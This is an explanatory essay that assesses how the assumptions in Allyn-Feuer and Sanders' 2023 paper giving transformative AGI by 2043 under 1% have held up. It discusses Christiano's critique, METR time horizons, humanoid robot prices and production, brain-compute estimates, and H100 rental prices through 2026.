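# How Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' 2023 AGI-timeline assumptions have fared since publication

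## What did the paper predict, and what have its authors said since?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that can do the whole range of work people do. Forecasts of its arrival differ enormously, partly because forecasters disagree about what would count. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (June 2023), Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a strict definition, which requires AI to do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. They put the chance of this happening by 2043 at 0.4%.

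Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the paper for the AI Worldviews Contest, in which Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, offered prizes for arguments that might change its views on AI timelines and AI risk. The contest's judges had put the probability of AGI by 2043 somewhere between 10% and 45%, so even the lowest judge's estimate was about 25 times the paper's.

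Both authors worked in AI. Ari Allyn-Feuer had a doctorate in bioinformatics from the University of Michigan and was director of AI product at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders had a doctorate in applied physics from Stanford, where he worked on possible successors to the silicon transistor. He then consulted for semiconductor companies, and by 2023 he was a research engineer at OpenAI. He wrote the essay in a personal capacity and said that nothing in it reflected OpenAI's beliefs or private information. Both men cited their forecasting records as a reason to take them seriously. Sanders listed high placings in several tournaments. Allyn-Feuer pointed to his public predictions. In 2016, for example, when several carmakers were promising otherwise, he predicted that the wide variety of rare road situations would keep highly automated cars off the market through 2021.

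The paper was not among the six winners that Schukraft (2023) named from 135 submissions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Prizes ranged from $25,000 to $50,000. The result is only weak evidence against the paper, because Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably have picked a different set, and that the judges liked some entries whose conclusions they rejected.

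### The bar

The contest defined AGI as AI that people could train quickly and affordably to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI and set the cost at under $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work. The AI also has to be working at scale by 2043, and the tasks include physical work. A system that could outthink every living scientist but cost $10,000 an hour to run would not qualify, nor would a cheap one that could draft contracts and write software but not clean a hotel room.

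This strictness explains a good part of the low number. Sanders wrote on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, that the odds of AGI by 2043 are "much, much higher" than the odds of transformative AGI, though he gave no figure. One reader there objected that the contest was really about whether AI might threaten humanity's existence, which an expensive superhuman system could do without robots capable of chores like folding laundry. The same reader noted that removing the requirements for low cost and good robots raises the authors' total to about 4%.

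### Ten factors, multiplied

The paper's method is a cascade: list the steps that must all happen, give each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiply. The mathematics is the chain rule of probability. For three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

and the same pattern extends to ten. Each of the ten conditional probabilities is a factor.

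| Factor | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| The cost of running AGI falls below $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
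| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

The last five are the derailment factors, which are easy to misread. The 70% for war, for example, is the chance that no war delays transformative AGI past 2043, which is much higher than the chance that no serious war breaks out. Together the derailment factors come to 38%. The first five factors alone bring the total down to about 1%, so the estimate would be very low even for a reader who expected no derailment before 2043.

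Multiplying ten probabilities usually gives a small number. Even ten factors at 80% each, which most people would call optimistic, multiply to only 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this. They defend the structure by saying that they chose generic steps that do not presuppose any particular kind of AI, and that they raised their estimates to fit a world already on its way to transformative AGI, where chip factories and power stations are built far faster than they were in 2023.

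The paper's estimate for 2100 is also some evidence in the authors' favour. The same cascade gives 41% for that later deadline. Its ten factors must average about 91% each to produce that result, so the method does not necessarily give a negligible probability. The authors are mostly sceptical about how much can happen in twenty years.

### Do the factors trade off against each other?

The most thorough criticism came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had earlier led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, in the EA Forum discussion. He objected that the argument needlessly requires success at every step, when in practice a very good result at one step can make up for a poor one at another. In one of his examples, a powerful enough AI could do physical work with existing robot bodies, while a weak one would need bodies far better than a human's. For an AI in between,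 a humanoid robot might be worth having even if it cost millions of dollars. There is therefore no fixed standard of "cheap, quality robots" to which one can assign a 60% probability. Chips raise the same problem, since the number required depends on how efficient the algorithms turn out to be.

He illustrated the general point with an analogy in which five uncertain quantities each have an even chance of being above their average, and the goal is to find the probability that their sum is above its average. Requiring all five to be above average gives 1 in 32, but the correct probability for the sum is 1 in 2.

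Sanders replied that the paper multiplies conditional probabilities. Some are far higher than the probabilities he and his co-author would give the same events in isolation, because they expect progress towards AGI to speed up everything else.

This answers several other readers' objection that probabilities can be multiplied only when the events are independent. The chain rule holds however closely the events are linked, provided that the conditional estimates are good. The rule does not answer Christiano's objection, though, because it gives the probability that all ten events happen, which equals the probability of transformative AGI only if all ten are necessary for it. In the analogy, careful conditioning gives the correct chance that all five quantities beat their averages, even when they are correlated, but that is still the wrong probability to estimate. Christiano replied in much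 the same way, saying that talk of conditional probabilities did not help.

How much this weakens the forecast depends on how the authors set the threshold for each factor, and the evidence on that is mixed. The cost factor holds up best. Its threshold is a combined software and hardware saving of five orders of magnitude, a hundred-thousandfold improvement, so fast progress in algorithms can offset a slow decade for chips. Sanders also pointed out that he and Allyn-Feuer forecast across a wide range of possible computing needs before settling on one figure, and Christiano withdrew part of his criticism of that factor as unfair. Offsetting between factors is harder to find. A forecaster can allow for it by lowering the threshold for chips or robots in futures where algorithms turn out better than expected. But readers can't tell from a single percentage in a table whether the authors did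 this thoroughly, and the robot factor in particular reads like a fixed requirement.

A second commenter criticized the derailment factors because the cascade has five rows for events that could slow progress and none for events that could speed it up. The commenter proposed three events that could speed it up: an international race to build AGI, an expensive superhuman AI that supplies the missing scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that greatly increases funding for the field. If each has a 5% chance of putting a lagging world back on schedule, and the paper's own numbers stay the same, the total rises from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it rises to about 3%. The commenter offered the 5% as an illustration and granted that rescuing a world thirty years behind schedule is harder than derailing one barely on schedule. Sanders readily accepted the point. He wrote that he and Allyn-Feuer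 had not explicitly given probability to such scenarios and that anyone who does will "end up with much higher numbers", which he called very reasonable, but he did not change the paper's headline forecast of "<1%".

Sanders thought his main disagreement with Christiano was about how quickly AI would improve itself, and Christiano agreed. If AI systems greatly speed up AI research, then algorithms, running costs, robots and chip factories all improve together, and it makes less sense to treat the rows of the table separately. Sanders expected a milder effect. By his count, OpenAI then had about 400 employees, and automating half their work would give it the output of 800, which he did not consider groundbreaking. He thought smart people were not scarce, since millions of them don't work on AI because nobody pays them to, and that even free labour would be limited by the supply of computers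 for experiments. He also argued that a fourfold rise in researchers' productivity would speed things up, but that researchers would still need time and computing power.

### The authors' statements since June 2023

Nearly all the comments on record since publication are from Sanders, and most date from the first few weeks. When asked whether the odds would rise steeply soon after 2043, he guessed 3% for 2053, "without much thought". He pictured the probability following an S-shaped curve, very low in the short term and starting to rise steeply some time after the twenty-year mark. Ten more years would allow time to build factories, collect training data and recover from setbacks.

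Sanders held several of the numbers loosely, including the 40% for fast learning. The worry behind that factor is sequential reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which each attempt depends on the result of the last, so adding computers does not speed it up much. Sanders told Christiano he was "pretty open to updating higher" and saw no insurmountable barrier. He added that his co-author was somewhat more negative, which is about the only difference between the two men that appears in the discussion.

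Sanders called the estimate of how much computing AGI will need, which underlies the factor for running costs, "the most uncertain part of our analysis". He told Christiano that good arguments could move him to cut the estimate by one or two orders of magnitude, which would add 10 to 20 percentage points to that factor's 16%. Sanders also allowed that the risk he and Allyn-Feuer had assigned to an invasion of Taiwan might be too high, because they had anchored on where chips were made in 2023. A world that had massively scaled up chip production would probably depend less on Taiwan.

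In the same period he set down two sets of expectations for 2030, which are more useful for checking than anything in the ten-row table. One was a list, posted on the forum LessWrong, of things that Sanders predicted would not exist by then:

- AI drivers that work in any country, or an AI that can get into a 2017 Toyota Prius and drive it
- AI swimming instructors, retail workers and managers, or AI chief executives running their own companies
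- AI that cleans his home
- AI that can do all of the job he held at OpenAI in 2023
- self-replicating AIs moving around the internet and acquiring resources

The other concerned self-driving, and he said which outcomes would change his view of AGI. He expected robotaxis to be all over the United States by 2030 but still rare in the rest of the world, so that outcome would leave his view unchanged. He would become more sceptical if robotaxis still struggled with crowded parking lots, and more optimistic if they became better than people across a wide range of driving skills, not only at avoiding crashes. He would be surprised if a system could quickly learn the signs and rules of new places, so that service spread rapidly from country to country, and would count that as strong evidence that AGI was closer than he had thought.

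Sanders also bet money against explosive economic growth with Matthew Barnett, a researcher who expected AI to cause it. Bryan Caplan reprinted the terms in *Explosive Growth Bet*. If gross world product or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous peak in any year before 2043, Sanders pays Barnett the value of $4,000 invested in an S&P 500 index fund in July 2023. Otherwise, Barnett pays Sanders the value of $1,000 invested the same way. These terms favour Sanders if the chance of such growth is below 20%, so the bet shows that he was willing to act on his scepticism but is little evidence of whether he would defend the paper's 0.4% estimate. The bet also concerns a slightly different event from the paper's forecast. In an exchange with Barnett before they settled the terms, Sanders argued that the first AGI would probably be very expensive and very uneven, and might need years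 or decades of improvement before it could raise world output by 30% in a year.

Schukraft posted the contest results on 30 September 2023, and Sanders replied that he was a bit disappointed. By his count, five of the six winning essays dealt with AI risk and only one with timelines. The timelines essay used interest rates to argue that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. In an undated comment, Sanders defended its reasoning and said his paper with Allyn-Feuer used a similar argument. A company with a 10% chance of capturing 10% of the value from ten years of a doubled world economy would have an expected gain of around $10 trillion, and AI companies' spending, hiring and valuations were nowhere near that scale. He admitted that the market's recent mispricing of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, weakened the argument.

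Sanders' latest relevant comments concern a study in which people sceptical of AI extinction risk debated at length with people worried about it. He disclosed that he had been one of two domain experts in the sceptical group, whose other members were forecasters with strong track records. He thought it was meaningful that many hours of research and argument had not moved the sceptics, even though the organisers had picked them for their scepticism. These comments were about extinction and did not change the paper's 0.4% estimate for 2043. A search through late 2026 found no revision of that estimate by either author, and no later public comment on it from Allyn-Feuer.

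### What can be scored before 2043

The headline probability would be hard to grade even after the deadline. If transformative AGI has not arrived by 2043, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders will have been right, but so, in a weak sense, will a forecaster who gave it a 30% chance. They gave that outcome a probability of 99.6% and the other forecaster gave it 70%, so the evidence would favour them by only 1.4 to 1. If transformative AGI does arrive by then, the evidence would favour the other forecaster by 75 to 1.

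The evidence behind the estimates is easier to check. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reasoned from 2023 chip prices, the growth of Nvidia and its suppliers, the cost of robots, and the slow progress of self-driving cars. All of these have changed since, and more than half the time to 2030, the date for Sanders' two sets of expectations, has already passed. Each factor in the estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The 46% for chips and power, for instance, assumes that cheap AGI and good robots already exist or are plainly coming, and Sanders said he would have gone much lower without that assumption. If the build-out is running ahead of the authors' expectations before those conditions hold, their 46% was probably too low. If it is running behind, that is weaker evidence against their estimate than it seems, because the demand they had in mind may not have arrived yet.

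If the authors expected something to be slow or expensive and it has already happened cheaply, that assumption has failed for good, but a pessimistic assumption that still holds in December 2026 could still fail over the next sixteen years.

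## Have AI systems and robots learned human work faster than the paper expected?

For computer work that a machine can check, AI has learned much faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. Progress on open-ended work and physical jobs is harder to judge. Three of the paper's ten factors depend on that progress: inventing the algorithms for AGI (which the paper gave a 60% chance), learning faster than humans (40%), and cheap, capable robots (60%).

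### Algorithms

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that "something fundamental is missing on the algorithm side". GPT models could not learn continuously, had little ability to plan, reflect or search, and were unreliable. One nonprofit had just shut down a chatbot for people with eating disorders, days after launch, because it gave harmful advice that had not come up in thousands of test conversations. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also thought it was a bad sign that nobody could say exactly what was missing.

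The biggest change since then is the reasoning model, a language model that learns by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers. Developers start with an ordinary language model and give it a problem whose answer a program can check. The model writes several separate attempts, and the program gives each correct one a mark of 1 and each wrong one a 0. Training then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. In a common version, the weight of attempt i in a group of n is its mark minus the group's average:

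Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n

If 4 attempts out of 16 succeed, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems have to be hard but ones the model can sometimes solve.

This training reinforces habits that lead to more correct answers, so nobody has to show the model how to plan or check its work. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an early demonstration in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where such training raised one model's score on a difficult high-school mathematics competition from 16% to 71% and the model began to re-examine its own steps. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models.

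By late 2026 AI was also contributing to original research. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point with the lowest total weight. This solved a problem that had been open for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that the three researchers had written that AI generated the main ideas. The 2023 paper's criticism of AI's planning, reflection and search no longer holds.

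### How long a task can AI finish?

The best-known measure of AI progress in software comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the AI on the tasks, and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the AI's estimated chance of success is 50%. Human time here is a measure of difficulty, and an AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

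GPT-4, the leading model when the paper appeared, could complete only tasks that take a person a few minutes. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites reporting by The Information. Faisal gives a doubling time for task length of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put it at roughly 210 days over the longer run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, so the 2026 figure continues the acceleration.

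Even people who follow these numbers closely have guessed too low. The August 2025 Redwood post forecast two-week horizons around the start of 2028, but at the current pace they would arrive in about March 2027. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March her forecast already felt much too conservative, because a new model had reached about 12 hours.

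*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up too large a share of computing spending to keep growing so quickly. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no sign of that slowdown yet.

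The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. Cotra's 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, an estimated horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

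A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can do may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If anything, this makes the recent gains more impressive, since they have come in the harder range.

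### From tasks to jobs

A week-long horizon does not mean that an AI can replace an employee for a week. METR's human testers are skilled, but they start each task without background, like a new hire or a freelancer, so someone who already knows the project would often be quicker. The tasks on METR's earlier list were also self-contained and mostly in software, with success criteria that a program could check. Most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score.

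Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 gave very different results. For GDPval, OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their work, then had experts compare the AI's results with a human's without knowing which was which. The best model won or tied on nearly half the tasks, and OpenAI reported 71% for its GPT-5.2 that December. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti, Menghini and colleagues, 2025) instead used 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. The best AI agent produced work a client would accept on only 2.5% of them. GDPval's tasks came with clear instructions and the necessary files, while the freelance projects were longer and messier. Both sets of scores predate the current models.

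The gap had not closed by late 2026. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its overall index of AI capability.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) goes further, using data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. Naam measured horizons as the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, and those estimated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure for the same model and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam's numbers imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The comparison is rough, because Naam converted a general capability index into METR horizons, and employees may give AI some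 tasks that nobody could complete. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or eighteen months of progress at the current rate. So even if Naam's figures are right, benchmarks may be only a year or two ahead of real-world performance, provided that the two improve equally fast. Naam argues that real-world performance is improving much more slowly.

AI models are still weak at continual learning. After a year at a company, an employee knows its customers, its unwritten rules and which colleague to ask. A typical AI model's internal settings do not change as it is used. Developers work around this with notes, searchable records and very long inputs, which let a model look things up but do not give it the skill a person gains through practice.

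Sanders told Christiano that forecasts above 60% for the algorithms factor were completely reasonable. The case for such a forecast is now much stronger. The remaining doubt is about whether AI systems can exercise judgment and learn on the job, and success in mathematics is only indirect evidence of either ability.

### The soufflé argument

The 40% factor is about the speed of learning. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders illustrated the problem with an AI chef that bakes a hundred soufflés, improving its technique after each one. A faster computer wouldn't speed this up, because each soufflé still has to bake. People need 20 to 30 years of this sort of practice to become chemists or lawyers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reasoned that if AGI arrived shortly before 2043 and learned the same way, AI chemists and lawyers would not be ready until about 2073.

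The time required is roughly

T = N × t,

where N is the number of rounds of learning that must happen one after another, and t is how long each round takes to give feedback. Running thousands of copies at once makes each round more informative, which can reduce N, but it cannot reduce t. Christiano suggested that existing methods might need something like 10,000 rounds. With one-minute feedback, such as a quick software test, that takes a week. With a one-hour task it takes about 14 months, which is why Christiano did not see the problem as a serious obstacle. But if the feedback takes three months, as it might for a decision about how to run a shop, 10,000 rounds would take 2,500 years. An AI would have to learn that kind of work some other way.

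Allyn-Feuer and Sanders named three possible solutions: realistic simulations, huge records of people at work, and many agents practising in parallel while they update a shared model. They doubted that any of these could cover enough of the economy in time. Reasoning models combine the second and third by learning first from an enormous body of human writing, then from huge numbers of parallel attempts that are checked automatically. This has solved the soufflé problem in mathematics and much of programming, and all copies of a model share any skill it learns.

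Reinforcement learning is still hard to apply to work where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. The METR update included tests of this kind of work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

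Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative and expect rapid progress to continue, but they think changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. If they are right about the chasm, good results in mathematics are weak evidence of how soon AI will manage a restaurant.

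The 40% estimate was reasonable for 2023 but looks low now. Sanders' main example of a hard case was teaching swimming, which an AI can't learn by trial and error on thousands of children at once. But it might learn most of the job from video, simulation and related skills, with little practice at the pool. The main uncertainty in this factor is whether skills transfer that well, which can't be judged from the verifiable tasks where AI has improved fastest.

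### Four slow fields

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders justified their caution about algorithms by describing four problems that looked far easier than AGI but had resisted years of work: driving, radiology, simulating a worm and walking.

**Driving** has changed the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote in 2023 that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had worked for 14 years without reaching human-level performance, and that investors valued it at only $30 billion. By February 2026 that valuation had risen to $126 billion. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers.

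The rare situations that worried Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are still a problem. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, though it said nobody had been hurt. Waymo has shown that AI can drive more safely than people where it operates, but not that AI can drive anywhere a person can. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' doubt that AI drivers would match human quality by 2043 now looks much too pessimistic, at least for city driving.

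**Radiology** has gone much as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and they pointed out that seven years later there was a shortage. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, found demand still rising. American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, and average pay had reached $520,000. By then regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology, up from about 200 in the paper's count. In one study Mousa cites, radiologists spent only about a third of their time interpreting images. Legal liability and insurance rules also slow adoption, so radiologists' job prospects are better evidence of how long a capable system can take to replace anyone than of what the algorithms can do.

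**Worm simulation** has advanced, but it matters least because few people expect AGI to come from copying brains, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders didn't either. They wrote that after a decade of effort, nobody had been able to make a simulated *C. elegans* crawl or eat, though the nematode has only 302 neurons. In *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*, Zhao and colleagues (2024) linked a detailed model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated body, which wriggled towards food in the zigzag pattern of a real worm. The worm's wiring map does not include the strengths of the connections, so they had to fit those to other data.

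The paper's criticism of robot **walking** was partly about method, because the best walking robots in 2023 relied on hand-written rules, while robots that used neural networks shuffled and tripped. Developers now routinely teach robots to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation, where thousands of virtual robots can train at once. This is the first of the paper's three ways around the soufflé problem, and it works because physics simulators can reproduce walking fairly well. In April 2025 the humanoid robot Tiangong Ultra finished a half-marathon in Beijing in 2 hours 40 minutes, with three battery changes and one fall. Hand use is harder to teach this way because simulators are worse at reproducing cloth, cables, food and other things people handle.

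### Robot bodies

The paper allows $10 of its $25 hourly budget for the robot's body. If a robot lasts 20,000 hours, somewhat longer than a long-haul truck, it can cost up to $200,000. To estimate how many robots the world would need, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that AI does the work of 500 million people, at 2,000 hours a year each, and that 80% of this work requires a body. That makes 800 billion hours of robot work a year, which would require 40 million new robots every year at 20,000 hours each.

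Prices are already far below the paper's limit:

| Robot | Advertised price | Cost per hour over 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's limit | $200,000 | $10.00 |
| 1X Neo (2025) | $20,000 | $1.00 |
| Unitree G1 (2024) | $16,000 | $0.80 |
| Unitree R1 (2025) | $5,900 | $0.30 |

These robots can't yet do most manual jobs. The two Unitree models are smaller than an adult and can't lift much, and the basic versions lack dexterous hands. No one has shown that they last 20,000 hours either. But a $20,000 robot would meet the $10-an-hour target even if it lasted only 2,000 hours, so there is plenty of room for better hands, repairs and a shorter life. Price was one of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' two main worries about robots, and it now looks like the smaller problem.

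The other was scale, where the gap is enormous. The research firm Omdia estimated companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The Chinese firms AgiBot and Unitree led with about 5,200 and 4,200, while Tesla and the American start-up Figure shipped about 150 each. Elon Musk had said Tesla aimed to build about 5,000 Optimus robots that year. In January 2026, he acknowledged that Optimus was not yet doing a significant amount of useful work in Tesla's factories.

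Robot production would have to grow by about 60% a year for 17 years to get from 13,000 robots a year to 40 million by 2042. That is fast, but not absurd for a young industry. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that Tesla took 13 years to go from its first sports car to making a million cars in a year. Not all robots need legs, and they expected wheeled machines to do some of the work.

Sustained growth will depend on whether employers find the robots useful, and many of the early buyers were laboratories, schools and exhibitors. The most detailed factory record comes from Figure's November 2025 report on a trial at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Over 11 months, its robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding, which was real production work but a single repetitive job. They ran for about 1,250 hours, roughly a sixteenth of the working life that the paper assumes for a robot. The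 Chinese robot maker UBTech told the Financial Times in early 2026 that its Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes.

The 60% estimate for robots is still plausible. Cheap robot bodies have arrived sooner than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected, but capable hands have not. The estimate is also conditional on AGI already existing to control the robots and help design better ones.

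## Has AI labour become as cheap as $25 an hour?

For many software tasks, AI labour already costs $25 an hour or less, counting only computing costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 16% chance that AI able to do nearly all human work would become that cheap to run by 2043, the lowest probability among their ten factors. They based this estimate on a comparison between computers and the human brain, so it depends on how much computing a brain does and whether AI needs as much.

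### How much computing does a brain do?

Two earlier reports for Open Philanthropy had tried to answer this. Ajeya Cotra started from the brain's roughly 1e15 synapses (the connections between neurons), each passing on a signal about once a second. Counting each signal as one operation gives 1e15 FLOPS, and Cotra often used 1e16 to leave some margin. Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods and got results from about 1e15 to 1e21. At the bottom of that range, a single H100 does as much computing as a brain, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered "an astonishing claim".

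Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised Cotra's figure by five orders of magnitude, three of them to account for the complexity of neurons. In 2021, Beniaguev and colleagues found that reproducing the signals of one pyramidal neuron, a common type in the brain, took an artificial network of about 1,000 units with hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders added that a synapse contains hundreds of proteins, which it wouldn't need if it only stored one number.

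The other two orders come from the time between signals. A neuron can fire about 100 times a second but on average fires only about once, and they argued that it also computes when it "decides" not to fire. Counting only the signals, they wrote, is like estimating the size of a computer file by counting the 1s and ignoring the 0s. So:

(1e15 to 1e16) × 1,000 × 100 = 1e20 to 1e21 FLOPS

This is the top of Carlsmith's range. He thought that 1e15 FLOPS would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 1e21 below 10%.

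Christiano was most sceptical of this part of the paper. He argued that if the estimate were right, copying the human visual cortex would take millions of times more computing than any AI system had ever used. Yet AI already matched people on a range of measurable visual tasks. By the same reckoning, GPT-3, the 2020 language model, should have had the abilities of a brain with about 1,000 neurons, roughly as many as three nematodes have. He was also unpersuaded by the argument about proteins, since synapses do many things besides computing.

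Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer did not think AI had to simulate neurons precisely, and that AI was already vastly better than brains at some tasks. This defends the brain estimate, but if AI can match the visual cortex with a millionth of the computing, the brain's FLOPS are a poor guide to what AGI will need. If the brain does far less computing than they thought, AGI probably needs less too. Either way, they should have given more weight to low computing requirements.

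### From the brain to 16%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed an H100 delivers 1e15 useful FLOPS, so a brain equivalent would need between 100,000 and a million of them. The cheapest H100 they could find for rent in May 2023 cost $4.76 an hour, and they assumed $2.50 to allow for economies of scale. At that price, a brain-equivalent AI would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. Electricity alone would cost about $100,000 an hour at the upper end. To reach $25 an hour, with some money left for training and a robot body, the cost would have to fall by about five orders of magnitude.

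Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were 99% sure that if cheap AGI arrived by 2043, it would be because AGI needed far less computing than a brain. They did not expect better chips to provide most of the cost reduction. Computing per dollar had improved by about 27% a year between Nvidia's A100 and H100. Fifteen more years at that rate, which would leave five for building factories, would give a 38-fold improvement. They also put the chance that a new technology would replace the silicon transistor in time below 1%.

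There are reasons to think it might. A call-centre worker's brain keeps its sense of smell and athletic reflexes running during every call, and an AI can leave those out. On the other hand, early versions of a technology are usually inefficient, and evolution had a very long time to improve the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders decided that they didn't know. They divided the possible requirements into ten bands, from 1e16 FLOPS or less up to 1e25 or more, and gave each a 10% chance. Only four bands can produce cheap AGI:

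| Computing needed | Hardware gain required | Chance of that gain | Contribution to the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e16 FLOPS or less | 10-fold | 98% | 9.8% |
| 1e17 | 100-fold | 48% | 4.8% |
| 1e18 | 1,000-fold | 8% | 0.8% |
| 1e19 | 10,000-fold | 2% | 0.2% |
| Total | | | 15.6% |

As a formula, the factor is

0.98 × P(1e16 or less) + 0.48 × P(1e17) + 0.08 × P(1e18) + 0.02 × P(1e19),

with every P equal to 10%. Nearly two thirds of the total comes from the first band, where hardware hardly matters. An AI needing 1e16 FLOPS would run on ten H100s, and at the paper's own price those cost exactly $25 an hour. The tenfold gain in the table only makes room in the budget for other costs. If running costs of exactly $25 counted as success, the same probabilities would give 26%.

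The even spread also fits poorly with the rest of the cascade. It gives the same 10% probability to an AI that needs ten billion H100s to run (1e25 FLOPS) as to one that needs ten H100s. But this factor assumes that researchers have found the algorithms for AGI, and Sanders told Christiano that this meant algorithms that work "with realistic amounts of time and compute". That condition should nearly rule out the top three bands, which start at 100 million H100s for each AI. Dividing their 30% evenly among the other seven bands raises the factor to 22%, without using any evidence from after 2023.

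### Chips have not beaten the forecast

The assumed price of $2.50 has held up well. One-year contracts for an H100 fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and rose to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals was at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

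A four-year-old chip rarely becomes more expensive. SemiAnalysis attributed the rise mainly to AI agents, which work through many steps and use far more computing than a chatbot. Some cloud companies had nothing left to rent out. The Chinese business site TMTPost (2026) reported that from 1 October one of them, Nebius, would charge $4.50 an hour for an H100 without a long contract, almost as much as the May 2023 price of $4.76. The shortage may now be easing. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply.

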